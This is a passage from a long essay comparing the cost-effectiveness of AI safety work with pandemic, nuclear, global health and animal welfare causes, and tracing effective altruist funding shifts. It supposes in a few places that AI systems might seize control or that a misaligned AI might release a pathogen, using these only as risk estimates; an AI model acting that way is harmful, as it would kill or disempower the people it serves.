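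Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists blame new technology for today's danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how that would cut the risk many times over. A world government, for example, would consider the safety of at most about twenty times as many people as a large country already does. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available. But it treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

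### Could AI end the dangerous period?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could make humanity safe, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) likewise says only that arguments which don't appeal to AI are too weak. This is a large gap for anyone interested in AI safety, because AI is the most plausible reason to expect risk to fall sharply.

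The risk of losing control to AI should be concentrated in the period when machines first become able to seize power, whereas an asteroid could strike in any century. If people get through that period with AI systems they can trust, those systems could help them build safe successors, stop anyone who tries to build dangerous ones, detect new diseases early, and enforce bans on weapons. The kind of lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could continue this work for millions of years.

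However, the same AI could invent new weapons faster than anyone learns to defend against them. A risk of 0.01% a century is about one in a million a year, and several rival powers with advanced AI seem unlikely to get the risk that low. A single world power might, but it would also make a permanent dictatorship easier to establish. If the safe centuries were worth only a tenth as much as v, the large numbers in the table would shrink roughly tenfold. Progress might also be so slow that the dangerous period lasts many centuries.

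Nobody needs to be confident that AI will bring safety for the possibility to dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 200v in the first case and 0.1v in the second, so its expected value is

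0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v

which is 21 times what it would be if the risk were certain to stay high. Almost all of that comes from the 1% chance, so a person who is unwilling to act on long odds will be less impressed.

It would take a lot of confidence to put the chance much lower. A constant risk of 20% a century gives humanity about one chance in five billion of lasting another 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Anyone who agrees with him and also thinks the present risk is high has to expect that the risk will probably fall if humanity is to last that long. They need a separate reason to think that it will fall soon and that AI will be the cause.

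## How does AI safety compare with other causes, dollar for dollar?

Most arguments for AI safety multiply a small reduction in risk by an enormous future. A simpler calculation ignores future generations. Suppose that $1 billion of extra safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. That reduction is invented, though it is what a project would achieve if the risk of takeover were 10% and the project removed a thousandth of it. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so the expected number of lives saved is

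8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

at about $1,220 each. If the same money lowers the risk by only 0.001 points, also an invented figure, it saves 82,000 expected lives at about $12,200 each.

Good health charities fall between the two. In *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, the charity evaluator GiveWell puts the average cost per life saved for grants made in 2022–24 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At $4,500 a life, safety work has to lower the risk by about 0.0027 points per $1 billion to do equally well. A passage quoted in the forum discussion *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* sets a stricter threshold of one point for under $234 billion, or about 0.0043 points per $1 billion.

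The calculation assumes that a takeover would kill everyone, which may overstate the case for safety work. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, the $1,220 figure doubles to $2,440. The calculation also leaves out harms other than death, so a takeover that left people alive and comfortable but powerless would count as no loss.

The comparison also depends on age, because the health charities mostly save young children, while a global catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average person alive today has 40 left, safety work at $1,220 a life costs about $30 per year of life, against $75 for a charity at $4,500 a life. Counting years instead of lives shrinks safety work's advantage from a factor of 3.7 to 2.5. All these adjustments are small compared with the tenfold gap between the two invented reductions in risk.

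### Pandemics and nuclear war

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* considers AI alongside two other dangers that could kill billions. It relies mainly on Ord's 2020 estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000, because humanity would probably recover. On these figures, AI is twice as dangerous as nuclear war if the concern is billions of deaths, and a hundred times as dangerous if the concern is only permanent losses.

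Other forecasts give similar probabilities. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. Its forecasts also implied a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would cut the world's population by at least a tenth within five years.

Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of a ten-year package for the US government. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The total is $319.6 billion, of which pandemic defences account for about $300 billion, and nuclear and AI work for at most $10 billion each. They round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the whole package lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people this decade by 0.1 percentage points.

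Assuming a world population of up to nine billion, including 330 million Americans, the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the government's usual cost-benefit test without counting benefits in the distant future.

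These are cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which multiplies the benefit by five. Using the department's main value of $11.8 million per life multiplies it by 1.7, and a 3% discount rate multiplies it by about 1.5. With all three changes, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. The result depends most on the assumed reduction in risk, which has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend that assumption by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

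The package saves five million expected lives worldwide at $80,000 each, or 25 million at $16,000 each on their preferred estimate. Either price is a bargain for a government willing to pay $7 million to save one American, but a private donor who ignored future generations could save roughly 3 to 23 times as many people for the same money through GiveWell's charities.

The AI part of the package might do better than the average. If it produced a fifth of the cautious 0.1-point reduction for its $10 billion, it would save lives at $10,000 each. Pandemic work has the separate advantage of also helping with ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than their pandemic measures would cost, so the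 spending can be justified without guessing the odds of an unprecedented event.

### Health charities and hens

Global health has far better evidence than any of these. Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year, and researchers can test nets and medicines in trials. GiveWell directed about $427 million in 2025, a total implied by its report that $303 million, or 71%, went to programmes other than its top charities. It aims to grant at least $500 million in 2026 (GiveWell 2026), and Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year.

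Improving farm animal welfare costs little per animal. The best-studied efforts are campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A researcher estimates that such campaigns help about 10 hens per dollar (range 3.6 to 29), in the comments on *Cross-Cause Fund*, a 2026 update from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated 11 hens per dollar (range 2 to 44) for $7.65 million that The Humane League spent in 2025.

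Comparing hens with people requires a moral judgement. Spending $4,500 on a good health charity saves one child, who might live another 60 years. Spending it on cage-free campaigns helps 45,000 hens, at 10 hens per dollar. The two are equally good if helping one hen is worth about 12 hours of human life (60 years divided by 45,000). At the ends of the range, 29 and 3.6 hens per dollar, helping one hen would have to be worth about 4 hours and 32 hours.

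Reasonable people could value sparing a hen from a cage at far more or far less than 12 hours. Rethink Priorities offers donors a quiz whose lowest option above zero gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's capacity for welfare. A commenter objected that a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so anyone who weighs animals by neuron count would want a figure 1,000 times lower. Estimates of the cost vary much less, by a factor of about eight.

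| Cause | Size of the problem | Spending or people | Cost of a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10% existential risk in a century (Ord, 2020) | A few thousand people | $1,220 or $12,200 per life, with invented reductions in risk |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% existential risk in a century (Ord, 2020) | $88.2 billion over five years, requested in the 2023 US budget | $16,000 to $80,000 per life, for the package covering all three dangers |
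| Nuclear war | 5% chance of full-scale war in a century (Ord, 2020) | At most $10 billion over ten years, proposed | As for pandemics |
| Global health | About 600,000 malaria deaths a year | About $427 million through GiveWell in 2025 | $3,500 to $5,500 per life, 2022–24 |
| Farm animals | Tens of billions of land animals killed a year | $7.65 million by one charity in 2025 | About 10 cents per hen |

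80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The pandemic figure is a request to Congress and the nuclear figure is a proposal, so neither measures actual spending.

### Adding future generations

The comparison changes completely once future people count. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then

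0.001 × 10,000,000 centuries × 10,000,000,000 = 100 trillion

They first apply this to asteroids. A $20 billion deflection system might halve the chance that an asteroid causes extinction this century, from one in a million to one in two million. That would save about 4,100 expected lives among people alive today, at nearly $5 million each, which is very poor value. If future people count too, it would save 50 million expected lives at $400 each.

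For AI, they suppose that £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of a catastrophe that leaves humanity's future nearly worthless by 0.001 percentage points. That would save a billion lives in expectation, or one for every £1, so a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 people. The best health charities save about four people for the same money. The AI donation would still do more good if the reduction in risk were 2,000 times smaller.

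This result depends most on the assumed number of future lives. An earlier version, quoted in the critical essay *Against Longtermism*, assumed one quadrillion future lives and estimated that $10,000 would save 100,000 lives. The best-known version, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), also considers that people might settle space or create digital minds. According to a forum post, *Paper summary*, it concludes that any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10²⁴. With the same reduction in risk, $10,000 would then save 100 trillion lives, a billion times as many as in the earlier version.

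All these figures depend on humanity having a good chance of reaching that future if it survives the present danger. In Thorstad's model, where every century is equally risky, the same reduction in risk would be worth only a small fraction of the value of one century. The figures also depend on whatever follows a catastrophe being nearly worthless, which may not be true of an AI civilisation.

### Putting every cause on one scale

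Rethink Priorities has built two models that compare causes directly. The first, published in 2023, used a range of possible values for each input and ran 150,000 simulations at a time. Each simulation drew one value for every input, then randomly selected whether the project succeeded, did nothing or backfired. By default the model counted only the first thousand years, but users could extend that period.

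Work on existential risk had by far the highest expected value when the future considered was long enough. But the estimates switched between positive and negative, and stabilized only after billions of simulations. Most of the value came from rare combinations of extreme inputs. The two most important inputs were how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space, and nobody knows much about either. The quality of each person's life made little difference. Among shorter-term causes, the best animal welfare work had a much higher expected value than the leading health charities.

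The second model dates from 2026 and guides a fund that spreads donations across causes. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* explains that the model divides each fund's effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. The model multiplies the benefit in each period by the weight a donor gives that period, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by a moral weight for the kind of benefit.

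In the first worked example, both donors care only about humans and give effects more than 500 years away a tenth of the weight of immediate ones. The table shows the scores for a donor who maximises expected value and for one who distrusts the most optimistic outcomes. The second donor counts outcomes fully up to the 97.5th percentile, then quickly reduces their weight, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

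| Fund | Maximising expected value | Distrusting the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

For the first donor, AI safety scores 26 orders of magnitude higher than health, but only a tenth as high as biosecurity or nuclear work. For the second donor, all three catastrophe funds are harmful, with GiveWell ranked first and the AI fund last. The AI fund's score for the first donor is positive only because a tiny share of extremely good outcomes slightly outweighs a large expected harm from the rest.

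The weight on the distant future matters at least as much as the attitude to risk. To bring the AI fund's first score down to GiveWell's, a donor would have to cut the weight on effects beyond 500 years from a tenth to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Rethink Priorities confirmed when asked that any weight meaningfully above zero gives these funds enormous scores. Its own fund therefore combines 14 sets of moral and factual assumptions, some of which ignore the far future altogether.

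AI safety receives nothing in any of the worked examples, which allocate up to $100 million, but this result is fragile. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says that the split of total extinction risk between AI, pandemics and nuclear war is uncertain, and that small changes to it can shift large parts of the allocation. Accepting Christiano's 2026 estimates of takeover risk could easily reverse the tenfold gap between biosecurity and AI.

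Another critic worried about who chooses the inputs. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, he argued that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, disputed this description and replied that anyone could check the published assumptions and object to specific ones. Published assumptions are easier to challenge than an unstated judgement, but publishing them doesn't help a reader who has no basis for choosing different numbers.

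### How much can a guess support?

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes. Greaves and colleagues assume that £1 billion removes 0.001 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package works out to between 0.00025 and 0.00125 points per $1 billion for the three dangers it covers combined. Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic figure for pandemic research is 0.000000002 points, about 500,000 times smaller than Greaves and colleagues' figure. Nobody knows which of these two figures is closer to the truth for AI.

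One reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing, only less openly. A donor who chooses malaria nets over AI safety has implicitly judged that the reduction in risk is small, or that future people count for little. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* points out that a 1% chance of success and a 0.001% chance have very different implications, although both might be called "unlikely".

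But an estimate with little evidence behind it deserves less trust than one from a trial. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes research on how uncertainty grows with time, and on why someone who updates on evidence might give less weight to longer-term estimates. Suppose a donor expects a typical good project to be worth 1 unit per dollar, and a speculative calculation puts one project at 1,000. If the calculation is as uncertain as the donor's starting view, with both uncertainties measured in orders of magnitude, a sensible best guess is halfway between them on that scale, at about 32, which is still very good but removes most of the project's apparent advantage.

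Other people worry more about the long odds than about the guesswork. In the example from Greaves and colleagues, spending £1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so a donor who gives £10,000, one hundred-thousandth of that sum, has a one in ten billion chance of making the difference. Even if the catastrophe were prevented, humanity would have only a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, so nearly all the expected benefit comes from a one in ten trillion chance of enabling 100,000 trillion lives. Someone who accepts every such bet could end up giving everything to a stranger who promises a large enough reward.

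A partial reply is that the catastrophe may not be improbable. Christiano's September estimate of a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years is much higher than the risks people insure against. The chance of making the difference is tiny only for a single donor, because thousands of people share the work. Shulman and Thornley's whole package has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe this decade, and acting on those odds is no stranger than many decisions governments make about rare disasters. This reply works well for the danger to people alive today, but it doesn't remove the second gamble, on a future that lasts a billion years.

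Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Someone who counts distant effects for AI safety should count them for other causes too.

### What if nobody can know the distant effects?

A donor may be able to tell whether safety work will make the distant future better or worse. Greaves and colleagues agree that most actions have unpredictable long-run effects, but they make an exception for actions that push the world towards a lasting state. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green, which rolls unpredictably but stays in the hole once it falls in. Human extinction would be such a lasting state, and so might rule by AI systems that can copy themselves indefinitely.

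Even people who can recognise a bad outcome may make it more likely by mistake. Greaves and colleagues gave OpenAI as one of two examples of organisations working to align AI with the right values. Someone who supported OpenAI for that reason in 2021 also helped a company that later led the race to build more capable systems. People still dispute whether this made humanity safer. A commenter in the forum discussion that mentions the $234 billion threshold thought it was unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

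Uncertainty about the distant future affects every cause, though. A child who survives malaria may have thousands of descendants, and nobody knows whether one of them will cure a disease or start a war. A donor who ignores all distant effects as unknowable can therefore use only the calculation for people alive today. By that calculation, AI safety does more good per dollar than GiveWell's charities only if $1 billion reduces risk by more than about 0.003 percentage points.

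### Avoiding risk and dividing the money

A donor might also want a good chance of achieving something. Someone who gives $4,500 to a malaria charity can be fairly confident of saving about one life, while someone who gives it to AI safety will almost certainly change nothing and might do harm. Rethink Priorities lets donors penalise funds for the chance of having no effect or the chance of doing harm.

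Caution can also count in favor of safety work. A cautious donor may want to avoid wasting their own money, or may want to avoid the world turning out badly. The second concern gives them an extra reason to fund work that makes the worst outcomes less likely, just as people buy fire insurance although they expect to lose money on it. This argument weakens if the work is nearly as likely to cause those outcomes as to prevent them.

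Donors who can't decide between moral outlooks could divide their money. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a donor with $10 million who is 80% confident in distrusting extreme outcomes and 20% confident in maximising expected value. If the donor splits the money between the two outlooks in proportion to that confidence, $8 million goes to GiveWell under the first and $2 million to biosecurity under the second.

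If the donor instead averages the scores, all the money goes to biosecurity, because its score under the less trusted outlook is huge even after being multiplied by 0.2. The AI fund is the worst choice by far, since its score under the more trusted outlook is −2.71 × 10³¹. The largest scores, positive or negative, dominate the average, so this method can reject AI safety as firmly as it supports biosecurity.

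Dividing the money prevents one outlook from deciding where all of it goes. But if the less trusted outlook is right, the donor has spent 80% of the money on something trillions of times less valuable, and if the more trusted one is right, the $2 million has done harm. Rethink Priorities prefers methods modelled on a parliament, in which imagined delegates represent the outlooks and bargain, each giving way on what matters least to the outlook they represent. It concludes that beliefs about animals, risk and unknowable effects matter at least as much as the cost-effectiveness figures.

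### What fast AI progress does to the other causes

A donor who expects AI to soon transform the world has to reconsider every cause. Rethink Priorities lets users multiply each fund's value by a factor that accounts for AI's effects. For example, AI might speed up medical research and make health spending more effective, or it might solve a problem before a slow project produces results.

AI could make a project's results irrelevant, either by causing a disaster or by solving the problem some other way, and this risk is greatest for slow projects. If the chance of this happening is 5% each year, a project that delivers its benefits in two years keeps 90% of its expected value, while one that takes 20 years keeps 36%. Distributing mosquito nets is therefore less exposed to this risk than a vaccine programme that needs two decades of research.

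Takeover would also cut short the lives that health charities save. If a child would otherwise live another 60 years, and there is a 10% chance that everyone dies in ten years, the child can expect 55 more years. The value of saving the child falls by only 8%, so even a large risk of takeover does little to weaken the case for malaria nets. To favour AI safety, a donor has to believe that a dollar spent on it reduces that risk enough to do more good than a dollar spent on nets.

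Rethink Priorities uses a cruder adjustment. Under a worldview with a 20% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, for example, it cuts the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI by 20%. Biosecurity scored ten times as high as AI safety in the worked example, so the discount would have to exceed 90% to put AI safety ahead.

Fast AI progress could make pandemic work more valuable. 80,000 Hours warns that even an AI system good only at biotechnology research could make dangerous pathogens easier to develop. If AI doubled the risk of an engineered pandemic, and defences still removed the same fraction of it, each dollar spent on them would avert twice as much risk. Mask stockpiles and early detection would also help if a misaligned AI system released a pathogen, so some pandemic work is AI safety work too. Nuclear work also overlaps with AI safety. Shulman and Thornley pass on a recommendation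 that governments keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and warn that new technology could upset the balance of deterrence.

AI could make work on animal welfare either less or more valuable. It might make cheap substitutes for meat and eggs, so that campaigns to improve farms bring only a few years of benefit. But if lock-in is close, present attitudes to animals could last for a very long time, and changing them now would have far more leverage than we would estimate by counting the hens helped.

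The best time to give also differs between causes. Rethink Priorities suggests that donors who simply maximise expected value should consider saving a good part of their money, since AI could bring very high investment returns and new ways to help. But it advises people who worry about AI safety to give more now.

### What the next dollar buys

A donor needs to know what an extra dollar will do, which can be much less than the average dollar has done, even at the best-studied charities. GiveWell reports that its 2025 grants were on average 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but that it generally considered anything estimated to be at least 8 times as cost-effective, so a grant that just met that standard was about half as good as the average. For cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities reduced one charity's own figure by 70% to allow for the best opportunities already being taken.

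Returns to AI safety should fall as its funding grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has received $1 billion so far and that each doubling of the total cuts risk by another 0.01 percentage points. The cost per life saved, counting only people alive today, then rises with each doubling.

| Total spending | Extra cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| From $1 billion to $2 billion | $1 billion | $1,220 |
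| From $2 billion to $4 billion | $2 billion | $2,440 |
| From $4 billion to $8 billion | $4 billion | $4,880 |
| From $8 billion to $16 billion | $8 billion | $9,760 |

In this example, safety work is less cost-effective than a charity that saves lives at $4,500 each if a doubling costs more than about $3.7 billion. For someone who accepts the estimate of 100 trillion expected future lives, the threshold is about $45 trillion. So a person who cares about the far future might keep favouring AI safety over health long after a person who cares only about the present had switched.

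That conclusion depends on returns falling no faster than this. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only that some longtermist work is the best use of money, not that society should spend vastly more on it. If a few billion dollars would pay for every good project, the next billion might achieve nothing, however many people could live in the future.

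The field has grown from fewer than a hundred people in 2018, by Garfinkel's guess, to a few thousand now. If there are 3,000, and progress depends on the logarithm of the number of people, an extra person today achieves about a thirtieth as much as one did then. But that assumes the problem is no easier to work on now, and the commenter sceptical of past work doubted that the first people in such a young field had easy discoveries to make. Extra money may even become more useful for a while, once researchers know which experiments to run.

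Funders also affect each other. If one donor pays for a promising AI project, a second donor who would have paid for it may spend the money elsewhere, so the first donor's real contribution is whatever the second donor's money buys instead. Rethink Priorities expects this to be a bigger problem in better-funded fields. It also warns that in AI policy, where many groups lobby the same governments, one group's mistake can harm the others.

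For a longtermist, the main alternative to AI safety is usually work on another catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on existential risk, allocated $34.33 million in 2025. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculates that 86% of it went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, or about $29.5 million and $2.4 million. If worldwide spending were split the same way, AI safety would need to be about 12 times as important and tractable as biosecurity for the next dollar to do equal good in both. Ord's estimates imply that AI is only about three times as dangerous as pandemics, though Christiano's recent figures imply a much higher ratio. Governments spend far more on pandemics than on AI takeover, so biosecurity as a whole is much less neglected than one fund's grants suggest. But the value of a donation depends on the specific project, and inexpensive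 pandemic research that no government will fund could easily do more good than funding a thousandth AI safety researcher.

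## How have effective altruists changed their priorities?

In 2018 effective altruists spent little of their money on AI. Garfinkel reported that only about 5% of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading grant-maker, went to work on AI risks. He said that how much effective altruists commit to AI should depend on the strength of the arguments for it, most of which nobody had yet worked out in detail.

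### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The table shows Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments. The technical research figures come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the rest come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

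| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | No figure yet |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The organisation gave away just over $1 billion in 2025, so about a third went to AI, roughly seven times the share in 2018. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of grant. AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, so it did not grow at biosecurity's expense.

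Funding for global health has surged too. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, though it called this a one-off in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell predicts in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that its total grants for the year will approach or exceed $1 billion, more than twice what it committed in 2025. If Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion on AI, $1 billion through GiveWell and $150 million on biosecurity, AI will receive just under half of that total, and a smaller share once farm animals and other causes are counted. GiveWell has also lowered its bar for funding from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient Giving has halved its own bar, so the last dollar each of them spends now does less good.

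Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his March 2026 Coefficient Giving letter, he admits that he kept expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who predicted AGI soon had been much more accurate than he was. He also makes a claim about tractability, which the case for AI has often lacked. He says that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments more useful, so the field mainly lacked money and talent rather than promising research ideas.

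Berger warned in the same letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, about as much as in all of 2025. It gave its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Faster decisions make sense if AI is close, but they leave less time to consider whether a project could do harm.

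### Who works on AI, and what members think

In 2018, Garfinkel guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety with the very long term in mind. One count for 2022 found about 400 full-time workers, 300 of them in technical research, and 80,000 Hours now estimates a few thousand. Some of the growth comes from a wider definition, because 80,000 Hours counts anyone focused on the most important challenges from AI.

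AI safety training programmes have grown quickly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, which prepares people for careers in the field. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

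Ordinary members' priorities have changed more slowly than funding has. In the community's 2019 survey, global poverty received the most "top priority" ratings, followed by climate change and AI. In 2024, about 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale, and AI tied with global health for the highest average. About 35% called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health, so Garfinkel's remark that most members did not put AI first was still true. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents on average gave about 37% to causes that help people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Highly engaged members gave longtermist causes 39%, compared with 30% from less engaged members. People choose whether to take this survey, so the results may not represent the whole movement.

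### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still gave advice on many others. In 2025 it decided to put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI is plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of 80,000 Hours' staff would have predicted five years earlier; people have a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are in place; and 80,000 Hours can help more people do so.

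The second reason bears most directly on leverage. Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 had no obvious decision to influence, whereas someone who joins a government's AI team in 2026 may help write rules that last. But laws can change, so the argument is much stronger if the early ones are hard to undo.

The organisation kept its old articles online but said it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build up effective altruism in general. It also raised its standards for listing jobs outside AI. It acknowledged that the decision would make other causes more neglected and called it a bet that might not pay off. It also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

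### Money from AI companies

In January 2026 the seven founders of Anthropic pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had just warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Forbes estimated at the time that each founder had about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By March it was worth about $38 billion, based on estimates in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It reached $112 billion when Anthropic went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about 14 times the total Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

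Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Much of this money may arrive late or never. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a fall in the share price would shrink their donations. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Effective altruists also remember Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation had promised large grants before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and some charities had to return money. Transformer reports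 that charities should not have to return gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the company later fails.

Not all of it will go to AI safety, either. The philosopher Peter Singer sees a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Woo writes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that wild animals might benefit, because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, which takes an interest in causes that most philanthropists overlook.

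The prospect of this money has already changed how others give. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pathogen-detection project, reasoned in December 2025 that if donations were going to surge the next year, a dollar given before then was worth more. Coefficient Giving likewise argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is more useful to them than money in two years. This is the opposite of MacAskill's case for saving, which assumed that later donors would have better opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) applies similar reasoning to health, where the funder worries there may not be enough plans ready to use billions of dollars.

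### Can donors from AI companies fund their own critics?

People who got rich building AI may soon pay for much of the work meant to keep AI companies operating safely. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the latest revision of the company's safety policy, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. He has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

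Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, does accept money from the large AI companies. METR harshly criticised Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that belonging to the same community does not always keep critics quiet. But a funder can have more effect by choosing which organisations grow than by pressuring any one of them.

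Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone doesn't prove her charge, since a funder could also doubt that her group's campaigns work. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

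The ties are often personal as well as financial. Berger disclosed that his wife works at MATS, which his organisation funds. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The organisations that monitor AI companies often employ people who think much like Anthropic's staff, so they could share their blind spots without anyone acting in bad faith. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it supplies a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Donations from Anthropic's employees will do little to correct them if the employees follow Coefficient Giving's advice.

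### Takeover, the classic causes, or the whole transition

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (October 2025) described a movement unsure of its purpose. AI safety had become a field of its own, and its student groups were often displacing effective altruist ones. Some people, especially those deeply involved in AI safety, were content to let effective altruism fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and persuading people to give.

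Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely has good reason to put almost everything into preventing it. Work that pays off only if humans stay in charge loses 10% of its expected value if the chance of takeover is 10%, half if it is 50%, and 95% if it is 95%. Christiano's figures are high enough to lower the value of such work meaningfully, but not to make it pointless. The case for concentrating on takeover also depends on whether another person or dollar can make takeover less likely.

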